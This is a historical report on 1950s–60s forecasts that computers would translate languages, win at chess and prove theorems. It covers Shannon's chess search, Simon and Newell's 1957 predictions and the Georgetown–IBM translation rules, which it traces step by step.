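# Early predictions of machine translation, game-playing and theorem proving, and what became of the methods behind them

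## Three tasks, early computers and the terms needed

In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers who had only just gained access to electronic computers predicted that these machines would soon translate between languages, win the world chess championship and prove important new theorems. Computers have since done all of this, but a prediction can come true decades late and through methods its maker never thought of. The central question is therefore which predictions came true, when, and by whose methods.

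### Why translation, games and proofs

A sentence, a chess position and a logical formula are all made up of symbols from a limited set. An operator can punch them on cards, so the machine needs no camera or microphone. People can also check the results. Anyone can see who won a game, a logician can go through a proof line by line, and a reader of both languages can compare a translation with its original.

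In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules define exactly which moves are allowed and what counts as winning. The game is neither trivial nor too hard to solve satisfactorily. Most people hold that skilful play requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". Chess also suits a digital computer because it is made up of separate squares, pieces and turns. Shannon's coding gave each square a number from −6 to 6, which showed whether it was empty or which of the twelve kinds of piece it held. He hoped chess would act as a "wedge" into problems of greater significance, including translation and logical deduction.

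Researchers chose among such tasks partly for convenience. In 1955 Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, set out to program chess with Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. Simon (1997) recalled in *Allen Newell* that they soon switched from chess to geometry and then to logic for "technical and accidental reasons". Any sufficiently hard task would serve their purpose, which was to understand human problem solving in general.

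In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 survey of the field, Marvin Minsky called a problem well defined if there is some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. Games with precise rules and theorem proving both qualify. Translation does not, or not in the same way, because two good translators will produce different texts and there is no rule for deciding which is right. Translation was attractive for practical reasons. In *Translation*, a memorandum he circulated from the Rockefeller Foundation, Warren Weaver (1949) described language barriers as a serious obstacle to international understanding. He thought work should begin with technical writing, arguing that in a mathematical article one can very nearly treat each word as having a single meaning.

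### The size and speed of an early computer

The IBM 701 is an example of the computers these researchers had to work with. IBM designed it for military and scientific calculation, and in January 1954 used it with Georgetown University to demonstrate Russian–English translation publicly. According to Columbia University's computing history, IBM built 19 of these machines and rented them out for about $16,000 a month.

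The 701's fast memory consisted of cathode ray tubes, which History of Information's *IBM Announces the 706 Electrostatic Storage Unit* likens to television tubes. One bank of tubes held 2,048 words, each a group of 36 binary digits, or bits. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that the machine had two banks but the translation program used only one. That bank held 73,728 bits, or about 9 kilobytes. The program packed five characters into each word, so a bank filled entirely with text would have held 10,240 characters, or roughly 1,700 English words, with no room left for instructions.

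The dictionary went on slower storage, four rotating magnetic drums that held another 2,048 words each. The machine could fetch a word from the tubes in 12 microseconds but needed about 40 milliseconds to fetch one from a drum, more than three thousand times as long. It read sentences from punched cards, each with at most 72 usable characters, at 150 cards a minute.

IBM says the 701 could do more than 16,000 additions or more than 2,000 multiplications a second. A survey of computers by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL, 1961) lists 456 microseconds for one multiplication, which agrees with IBM's figure. Ubell (1954), in a newspaper report on the 1954 demonstration, put the work of translating one sentence at about 60,000 operations. At the 701's addition speed, that would take nearly four seconds, not counting time spent waiting for the drums. Random errors shut the machine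 down twice during the demonstration.

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 1.9 million times the capacity of that single bank of tubes. If one of its processor's several cores runs at three billion cycles a second and completes one multiplication per cycle, that core multiplies about 1.5 million times as fast as the 701.

### Search trees, evaluation functions and heuristics

A search tree is the branching set of moves or proof steps that a program can consider from a starting point. Shannon drew a small one for chess. White has three possible moves, and Black has three possible replies to each, which makes nine positions at the ends of the branches. The tree is two plies deep, where a ply is one move by one player. Each of the nine positions has a score, and higher scores are better for White. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, which in Shannon's example is +1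 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White should therefore play the first move. This procedure, called minimax, chooses the move that gives the best outcome if the opponent makes the best replies.

The numbers come from an evaluation function, a formula or network that scores a position without searching further. Shannon's illustrative formula gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each of certain pawn weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and then subtracts Black's total from White's. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, and the sides otherwise match. The material score is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. If White also has 30 legal moves to Black's 25, mobility adds 0.5 and the total is +1.5.

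Such a score is an estimate. A few games have an exact evaluation function. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. No simple formula of this kind is known for chess. Shannon's formula also misleads in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White a queen ahead. Shannon therefore wanted programs to keep searching until the position was quiet and to apply the formula only there.

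A program would not need estimates if it followed every line to the end of the game, but the tree is far too large. Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. Forty such pairs of moves give 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play. Each further ply multiplies the work by about 30, so if every move were examined, a computer 1.5 million times as fast as the 701 could look only about four plies deeper in the same time.

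Programs therefore needed heuristics, which are rules that guide a search towards likely solutions without guaranteeing that it will find one. A chess program that examined only captures and checks, for instance, would finish much sooner but would sometimes miss a winning move that was neither. Minsky used the word more loosely, for any trick that makes problem solving more efficient, and he was willing to accept occasional failures in return for better overall performance.

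### Formal proofs and two kinds of logic

A formal proof is a list of lines in which each line is either a starting assumption or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. Here is a short one, where the letters stand for whole statements:

1. p (assumption)
2. p implies q (assumption)
3. q implies r (assumption)
4. q (from lines 1 and 2)
5. r (from lines 3 and 4)

Checking this proof takes no insight. Its only rule lets anyone who has "A" and "A implies B" write down "B", and a program can apply the rule by comparing the shapes of the lines. Finding a proof is harder, because at each stage many steps are legal and few help to reach the theorem. One can also start from the goal. Here, r would follow from q, q would follow from p, and p is an assumption. The Logic Theorist, the program that came out of Newell's project, worked backwards in this way from the theorem to the axioms. Simon described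 the way it found proofs as selective search.

The example belongs to propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A machine can settle any question in it by trying every combination of true and false, of which there are four for two statements and 1,048,576 for twenty. Predicate logic adds objects, their properties, and the words "all" and "some". These are needed to show that if all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal. Propositional logic can represent this argument only as three unrelated statements, p, q and r, and r does not follow from p and q. Predicate logic represents the parts of each statement, so the general claim about humans can be applied to Socrates. Most of mathematics needs predicate logic because its theorems concern all numbers or all triangles, and no machine can check infinitely many cases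 one at a time.

### A translation rule

Russian puts the two words for "major general" in the opposite order, *gyeneral mayor*. In the Georgetown–IBM program, the dictionary entry for *gyeneral* had the code 21 and the entry for *mayor* had the code 110. When the program reached a word with code 110, it checked whether the preceding word had code 21 and, if so, printed the two English words in reverse order. Rule-based translation consists of a dictionary and hand-written rules like this one.

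Besides word order, translation has to deal with words that have more than one meaning. "Fast" can mean "rapid" or "motionless", and Weaver observed that a reader who sees only that word, through a hole in a sheet of paper, cannot tell which is meant. If the hole is wide enough to show enough words on either side, the meaning becomes clear. Weaver thought statistics should settle how many words are enough, and he expected the number to vary with the type of writing.

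### What a forecast can get right, and what can become of a method

A forecast can be right about the feat, the date or the method and still be wrong about the others. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon predicted in 1957 that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That prediction names a feat and a date. Shannon described a method in detail, but the feat he forecast was modest, a "tolerably good" game, and his date for the whole list of machines was only the "immediate future", which is too vague to be proved wrong.

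The feat needs the most care, because its wording determines what would count as achieving it. Weaver would have been content with scientific translations that were inelegant but intelligible, and he was pessimistic about literature. A program that produced clumsy but usable chemistry abstracts would fulfil his hope but disappoint anyone who had read a promise of "translation" without qualification. The forecasts often don't specify a method, and the programs that the forecasters wrote are then the best guide to what they expected to work.

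This report describes each method from this period as kept, changed, replaced, or dropped and later revived. "Kept" means that current systems use the same procedure for the same job, even if they run it much faster. "Changed" means that the component has the same job but people build it differently, as when a neural network scores chess positions instead of a formula with hand-chosen weights. "Replaced" means that a different method now does the job, as would happen to the rule for *gyeneral mayor* in a system that learned word order from examples. "Dropped and later revived" means that researchers abandoned an idea, or never seriously tried it, and others took it up after a long gap. Weaver's statistical approach is an example. He thought perfect translation was almost surely unattainable, but expected that a process could keep its errors below a stated percentage. The first translation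 programs relied on hand-written rules instead. History of Information's *The Origin of Statistical Machine Translation* notes that some have called his memorandum the origin of statistical machine translation, a later method that uses probabilities estimated from texts that exist in both languages.

Whether a method counts as kept depends somewhat on how broadly one describes it. Searching a tree of moves may count as kept even if giving a bishop three points does not, so a fair comparison requires naming the particular procedure.

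No single kind of evidence covers the feat, the date and the method. A written forecast shows what its author expected, if the words are the author's own. Hutchins cautions that nobody knows whether the predictions that newspapers attributed to Georgetown's Léon Dostert in 1954 were in his words. A running program, which Simon called "the moment of truth", is stronger evidence because it proves that a method works on at least some inputs. The method may still fail on others; the Georgetown group, for example, wrote some of its dictionary entries and codes specially for the sentences it demonstrated. A theoretical argument can show that a procedure will become hopelessly slow as problems grow, but the argument applies only to that procedure, and a good heuristic may avoid the problem. Ratings and matches measure strength against particular opponents and can date a victory, but they do not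 separate the program's contribution from the hardware's. The results of translation tests depend on the choice of texts and readers. A checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but mathematicians must still judge its importance. The design of a current system shows which old methods it contains, but not how much worse it would be without them. Running an old program on a new machine comes closest to separating the effects of method and hardware, but it requires the original code or a description exact enough to rebuild it.

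## What the pioneers predicted, in their own words

Only three of the well-known early forecasts gave a date for machine translation, chess or new theorems. Newspapers attributed one to Léon Dostert of Georgetown University in 1954, and Herbert Simon read out the other two at a banquet in 1957. Most of the rest concern machines that would match human abilities in general. Later writers have shortened some of these statements, changed the date of one and repeated another that its supposed author denied making, so the original wording and setting matter.

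### Translation, chess and theorems

Georgetown and IBM showed their Russian–English program to the press in New York on 7 January 1954. According to the *Christian Science Monitor*, whose report Hutchins quotes, Dostert said that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation "may well be an accomplished fact" in important functional areas of several languages. That puts the predicted date between January 1957 and January 1959. The forecast is limited to particular fields, is hedged with "may well be", and doesn't specify how good the translations would be.

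The *New York Herald Tribune* reported an estimate that 100 rules would govern 20,000 words. The program on show had six rules and 250 dictionary items, so the estimate allowed for 80 times the vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules. Most new words would have to fit existing rules. The newspaper also reported, without giving a date, that the machine would eventually find the right meanings of "taxi" and "apron" in a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane and then did housework.

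The newspapers' wording is uncertain, so the assessment Dostert published a year later is a better guide to his views. He wrote that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation" and had not confirmed any need for people to edit the text before or after translation. Hutchins considers such claims unjustified after so small a trial and reads them as hopes for later research. Dostert also wanted the demonstration to attract funds, which gave him a reason to be optimistic in public.

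The chess and theorem predictions come from an address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions such as production scheduling. Simon gave the address, which he and Allen Newell had prepared together. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), describes their partnership with a line from Genesis about Jacob's voice and Esau's hands.

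The blog Conversable Economist reprints much of the argument. Simon told his listeners that their methods worked for well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known computations. Most of an executive's important decisions are different. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words, and no formula ranks the possible drafts. Simon said that heuristic programs were beginning to let computers handle problems of this kind, and he made four predictions for the next ten years:

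1. A digital computer will hold the world chess championship, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer will compose music that critics credit with "considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

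He based these predictions on what programs could already do and how fast the research was moving. He also warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. The Logic Theorist found proofs in logic, another program designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint. For games he could cite one program that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that played chess at a rudimentary level. This was weak support for predicting a championship within ten years. The prediction about the theorem had somewhat better support, since a program was already finding proofs, although of theorems people had already proved. He mentioned translation as a subject of current research but predicted nothing about it.

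The logician Hao Wang programmed an IBM computer to prove theorems in the summer of 1958. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), he expected machine proofs of "difficult new theorems" in "the not too remote future", without giving a date. He thought computers would be of practical use sooner for formalizing and checking proofs that people had already outlined. His original plan was to use textbooks on number theory, calculus and geometry as outlines and have the machine fill in the gaps.

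Wang's reason for this order was partly theoretical. A machine that works through every possible proof in order of length will eventually find a proof if one exists, but if none exists, the search may never end, and no one can tell whether to keep waiting. A correct outline from a mathematician removes that uncertainty and narrows the search. Wang compared checking new results to debugging a program. He hoped that machines would eventually do "a major portion of the work" of research mathematicians, but he thought it would be harder to mechanize the choice of interesting conjectures and useful definitions.

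### Machines that match people

Alan Turing made the most exact of the general forecasts. In the philosophy journal *Mind*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and has to decide which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of deciding correctly after five minutes. A machine could meet this standard even if interrogators identified it correctly in most games, though guessing alone would be right half the time.

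His forecast assumed a computer that could store about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, some 13,600 times as much as the bank of tubes that held the Georgetown–IBM program. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He presented both as conjectures, and argued that conjectures suggest useful research and do no harm if readers can tell them from proved facts.

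In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College studying artificial intelligence. They hoped for a "significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including how to make machines use language and form abstractions. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 1*, classify the proposal as a plan, a claim that a given effort will produce a given result. They consider it careful for its time because, for instance, the organizers knew that exhaustive search is inefficient. They also think it should have expressed more doubt about which parts would be difficult. In their reconstruction, which they admit is subjective, the organizers had succeeded before with simple models of complex problems and assumed that the same approach would work for language and abstraction.

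Other forecasters gave dates, and the mathematician I. J. Good also gave ranges. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, quotes several of Good's. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. The guess applied only if people built one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for a machine able to design its own successors, at a cost between about $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 his date for an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, was 1994, give or take ten years. Good's central dates were 20, 16 and 24 years away when he gave them, although the machines he described were not quite the same.

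Minsky set looser deadlines. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. In 1967 he was more definite, writing that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that means 1992 to 1997.

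These forecasts mention none of the three tasks, but some researchers connected chess to general intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, according to which the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. Someone who believed this would treat progress at chess as progress towards a general machine. But this was an assumption about the mind, and a program could become strong at chess even if the assumption was false.

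### Bellman's objection

In the 1957 address, Simon also said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that the range of problems they could handle would grow until, "in a visible future", it covered everything to which people had applied their minds. He gave no number of years for this and kept it separate from the four ten-year predictions.

Richard Bellman, the mathematician who introduced dynamic programming, an optimization method, protested in the same journal. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) began with mock advice for anyone hoping to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." He called this the Principle of Optimism. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* quotes his more serious complaint, that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think,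 learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean when applied to machines.

In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell wrote that Bellman had accused them of being "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and they set out to answer each charge. They said they had not explained the three words they had applied to machines because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

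That reply rules out any special, weaker sense of "thinking" for machines, but it does not supply a test. People usually credit one another with thought without agreeing on a criterion, so two observers of the same program could still disagree about whether it was thinking. Turing had avoided this difficulty by specifying a game and a score. Bellman's point about vocabulary also does not affect the chess and theorem predictions, because anyone can establish who holds a chess title without deciding whether the holder thinks.

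Simon never withdrew the predictions. William Rapaport, a computer scientist writing about the Turing test (the usual name for the imitation game), emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had appeared in print (Rapaport and Simon 1998). Simon answered that the four predictions had nothing to do with that test and that Rapaport should read the whole 1958 article to understand the reasons for them. He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

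Simon did not say in what sense they had succeeded. The 1958 article is better evidence of his reasoning than the email, which he wrote four decades later. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that people unconsciously revise their memories of their own forecasts in their favour, and advise relying on what the forecaster wrote at the time.

### How quotation changed the forecasts

Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser lists this among the most quoted early AI forecasts and includes the surrounding passage, where Simon discusses how people and machines would divide work. Simon's answer was comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do the job for which they give up the least by not doing other work.

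Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or repair four pumps, while a person can process five invoices or repair two pumps. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to repair one pump it could process 25 invoices, while the person could process only two and a half. The firm therefore gets more done if the person repairs pumps. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in some kinds of problem solving, some face-to-face services, and work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

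Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear whether Simon was predicting machines with human-level intelligence. The passage shows that Simon did not expect people to be out of work by 1980. It is weaker evidence that he meant the technical claim modestly, since comparative advantage would leave people with jobs even if machines were better at everything, as in the example of the pumps. Simon separated what machines would be capable of "technologically" from what people would do "economically", and he stated no exceptions to the technological claim.

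Even a well-informed writer can alter Simon's sentence. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI and his friend, refers in her memoir *This Could Be Important* to his "flat 1965 assertion" that in twenty years a machine would do any job a human could. Her wording moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. It also changes a claim about what machines could do into one about what they would do, which depends on wages and prices as well as engineering.

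Cutting a sentence short can change its meaning just as much. Conversable Economist ends the fourth of Simon and Newell's predictions at "qualitative statements", omitting that these statements would be about computer programs. Psychologists can express almost any theory in qualitative statements, so the shortened prediction could hardly fail. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite Turing's paper for the prediction that an AI will "pass the Turing test by 2000", their example of a dated prediction. Their summary omits the five minutes of questioning and the 70 per cent threshold for correct identification, so it doesn't define what passing means.

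The most doubtful quotation comes from a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this timetable too optimistic and often said they needed 15 years.

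Minsky denied having said it, and in a 1997 interview he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found reports of the denial in two histories of AI, one of which mentions a long written rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had worked with the robot Shakey, said that many of the direct quotations in Darrach's article were imaginary or out of context. He also said that Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, but that the group was changing computers during his visit and never showed him the robot working. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Turing "Ronald".

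All this makes the article poor evidence for anyone's exact words. But Muehlhauser did not find the rebuttal itself, and Minsky's later account of his own caution is hard to confirm. Minsky recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing it dates from 1981. The forecast Minsky published under his own name in 1967 is evidence of his optimism that does not depend on Darrach.

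### Contemporaries who expected less

Some of the people who knew the early programs best were more cautious. Neil Macdonald, who covered the 1954 translation demonstration for *Computers and Automation*, compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight and said a vast amount of work remained. According to Hutchins, other translation groups disliked the publicity and the practice of announcing research in newspapers.

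J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, argued in 1960 for close cooperation between people and computers. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". His central date was the same as Simon's, but unlike Simon, he had little confidence in it and recommended work that would be worthwhile whether the date was right or wrong.

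In 1950 Shannon had hoped that chess would lead on to translation and logic. By 1961 he was more specific about the obstacles, and said at a panel discussion that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. Two years later he called the results of machine translation "only mediocre", though perhaps good enough to convey the general idea. He thought first-rate translation would require a computer to have at least some primitive notion of meaning, which might take time and significant innovation. He was more hopeful about heuristic programming, where he expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells in that time, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

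John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was still more sceptical at the 1961 discussion. McCarthy told him that his picture of computing was "static" and based on practices already going out of date. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Many of the forecasts, like Shannon's of 1950, gave no definite deadline.

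### Surveys and collections of forecasts

Quotations from a few prominent people cannot show what researchers in general believed. The earliest survey Muehlhauser found is Donald Michie's, which in 1972 asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The survey did not ask how confident they were.

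AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, which counts 63 respondents, puts the median at 50 years. Respondents apparently had no options between 20 and 50, so someone who expected 30 years had to choose a figure that was too low or too high. Even so, most of these scientists did not share the timetables of Simon or Minsky. But the survey came 15 years after the banquet in Pittsburgh, and many people may have lost their optimism by then, so it cannot show that Simon and Newell were more optimistic than their colleagues in 1957.

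The evidence for earlier years is a collection of public statements compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed an early version of it. Six of the statements date from before 1980, and AI Impacts found that all six predicted human-level AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, the chance of all six falling below the median would be about 1.6% (½ to the sixth power). The early statements therefore look more optimistic, but there are only six, and they are not a random sample.

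Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in the collection by who made them. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, one of whom helped found MIRI. A single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 produced 23, and the other 19 came from outside these groups. Muehlhauser suspects that people with different professional contacts would have found a different set of forecasts, and he found several early ones missing from the collection.

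Failed forecasts are also an unfair sample of what people predicted, because the forecasts with the shortest deadlines fail first. Suppose that in 1960 three researchers predicted a human-level machine in 10, 20 and 30 years. Someone who looked for failures in 1975 would find only the first, and might conclude that everyone in 1960 had expected success within a decade. AI Impacts raises this objection to Armstrong and Sotala, who compared failed forecasts with the whole collection, found the two similar and inferred that recent forecasts were probably just as unreliable.

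Fame has a similar effect, since a bold forecast that fails makes a better story than a cautious one. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications did not mention how soon human-level machines might arrive, and he suggests that sceptics had less reason to write about dates than enthusiasts did. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, based on his reading of the originals, but thinks later writers commonly exaggerate the best-known examples. He guesses that if he had studied the question for more than 40 hours at the time, he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce. As he admits, this guess is hard to trust fully because he already knew what happened next.

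The collection offers almost no help with translation, chess and theorems. MIRI's contractors were looking for forecasts of human-level AI, so the predictions about chess and theorems fell outside their search, as did Dostert's about translation. As far as Muehlhauser's account shows, no one surveyed researchers at the time about when a computer would win the chess championship. Averaging the general forecasts would reveal little about the three tasks, since a machine might master one of them long before it matched people at everything else.

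### Deadlines and tests of success

Several of the forecasts are unclear about what would fulfil them. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the chess champion, but Rapaport remembered it as a prediction that a computer would beat the champion. A computer that won a match with no title at stake would fulfil only Rapaport's version. Simon and Newell also made an exception for rules that bar computers, but did not say whether playing strength alone would then be enough.

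"Important" is even harder to define. Wang suggested calling a theorem "deep" if its statement is short but all its proofs are long, which a machine could at least estimate. But a theorem that is deep in this sense might interest nobody, and Wang acknowledged that he had no good mechanical way to recognize in advance which results would become central to mathematics. The table counts the ten-year deadlines from the date of the speech, not its publication.

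| Forecast | Deadline | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: the imitation game | About 2000 | An average interrogator identifies the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes |
| Dostert, 1954, as newspapers reported him: translation | January 1957 to January 1959 | Computers translate in important fields of several languages, at an unstated level of quality |
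| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess | November 1967 | A computer is world champion; the wording is unclear if the rules exclude it |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: mathematics | November 1967 | A computer both discovers and proves a new theorem that mathematicians consider important |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music | November 1967 | Critics find considerable aesthetic value in music that a computer wrote |
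| Simon and Newell, 1957: psychology | November 1967 | Most theories are programs or describe the characteristics of programs |
| Good, 1959: a "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Unclear, though he expected a good enough one to design better machines |
| Wang, 1960: checking proofs | None, but before new theorems | Mathematicians use machines to fill in and check outlined proofs |
| Wang, 1960: new theorems | "Not too remote future" | Machines prove difficult theorems that nobody had proved before |
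| Simon, 1960: human work | 1980 | Machines are technically capable of every job, whether or not employers use them |
| Minsky, 1961: general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Machines surpass people in general intelligence, which he said "may" happen |
| Minsky, 1967: artificial intelligence | One generation, or about 1992 to 1997 | Few intellectual abilities remain beyond machines |

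## The first translation programs and the 1954 demonstration

When Dostert made his forecast in January 1954, the Georgetown–IBM program was the only one that had translated sentences on a computer. Earlier researchers had worked on paper or imitated a computer with punched cards, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. The program was small, and its makers published enough of its rules and dictionary for a reader to work through its sentences by hand. It translated the sentences well, largely because its makers had chosen ones it could handle.

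Dostert came to machine translation from interpreting, having set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials with equipment that IBM donated. In June 1952 he went to the first conference on machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as a sceptic, and left convinced that a small experiment would achieve more than further theory. He took the idea to Thomas J. Watson, IBM's chairman and an old friend. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, wrote the rules and the dictionary. Peter Sheridan, a mathematician at IBM, turned them into a program of about 2,400 instructions, according to Macdonald's *Language Translation by Machine* (1954).

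### How the program looked up words

The dictionary had 250 entries. Some were whole Russian words and others were stems or endings, since Russian nouns and adjectives change endings depending on their role in the sentence. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three numeric codes. The first code selected a rule, and the other two were cues that the program looked for in neighbouring words when it applied a rule.

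Sheridan (1955), in *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701*, describes how the program looked up Russian words. It used an index to find where the entries for each letter began on the magnetic drums, then compared the Russian word with those entries letter by letter. If no entry matched the whole word, it took the longest stem that matched and then searched for the ending. It copied the English equivalents and codes into the fast memory, and applied the rules only after it had looked up every word in the sentence.

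The entry for the short stem *ugl-* filled ten of the machine's 36-bit words. The four drums held 8,192 such words, enough for about 800 entries of that length. The Globe and Mail (1954) put the limit lower, at about 500 words. Dostert's 20,000-word vocabulary would therefore have needed far more storage, as well as more rules.

### The six rules

Macdonald and Sheridan both print the rules in full but number them differently, so this table identifies each rule by the code that triggers it.

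| First code | Where the program looks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Third code of the preceding word | Reverses the two words if it finds 21; otherwise keeps their order |
| 121 | Second code of the next word or ending | Chooses the first English equivalent for 221, the second for 222 |
| 131 | Third code of the preceding word | Chooses the second equivalent and keeps the order if it finds 23; otherwise chooses the first and reverses the order |
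| 141 | Second code of the preceding word | Chooses the first equivalent for 241, the second for 242 |
| 151 | Third code of the next word | Chooses the second equivalent if it finds 25; otherwise the first |
| None | Nowhere | Chooses the first equivalent and keeps the order |

The program matched numerical codes and had no information about grammar, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb, so the same rule could do unrelated jobs. The rule that turns *gyeneral mayor* into "major general" also handles *Kraxmal virabativayut yiz kartofyelya*, literally "starch they-produce out-of potatoes". *Kraxmal* has the code 21 and *virabativayut* has 110, so the program reverses them and prints "They produce starch out of potatoes".

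In 1967, Garvin counted this reuse of rules as a strength. Hutchins thinks it made the program harder to extend and made the rules look as if Garvin had devised them just for the sample sentences. Sharing rules saved instructions on a small machine, but it left linguists without a general principle for choosing a new word's codes.

### "Magnitude of angle", step by step

One of journalists' favorite sentences was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The program divided its eight words into 13 dictionary entries. In Sheridan's table, reproduced here with a column for the result, a dash means the entry has no such code or equivalent.

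| Russian entry | First equivalent | Second equivalent | First code | Second code | Third code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | – | – | – | – | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal | angle | 121 | – | 25 | angle |
| -a | of | – | 131 | 222 | 25 | of, placed before "angle" |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | – | – | – | – | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation | the relation | 151 | – | – | the relation |
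| -yem | by | – | 131 | – | – | by, placed before "the relation" |
| dlyin- | length | – | – | – | – | length |
| -i | of | – | 131 | – | 25 | of, placed before "length" |
| dug- | arc | – | – | – | – | arc |
| -i | of | – | 131 | – | 25 | of, placed before "arc" |
| k | to | for | 121 | – | 23 | to |
| radyius- | radius | – | – | 221 | – | radius |
| -u | to | – | 131 | – | – | nothing |

The stem *ugl-* has the first code 121, so the program reads the second code of the entry after it. The second code of the ending *-a* is 222, which selects the second equivalent, "angle". In *uglya* the ending is *-ya*, which has 221 in Garvin's dictionary and selects "coal". Hutchins swaps these two codes in one paragraph of an earlier, shorter account, but the table in that account agrees with Sheridan's and Macdonald's.

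The program next reaches the ending *-a* itself, whose first code is 131. It looks for 23 in the preceding word, *vyelyichyina*, and does not find it. It therefore chooses "of" and reverses the order, which turns "angle of" into "of angle". The same steps produce "by the relation", "of length" and "of arc". The last ending, *-u*, would add a second "to" and make the sentence end "to to radius", but the preceding word, *k*, has the code 23. The program therefore chooses the second equivalent, which is empty, and prints nothing for the ending.

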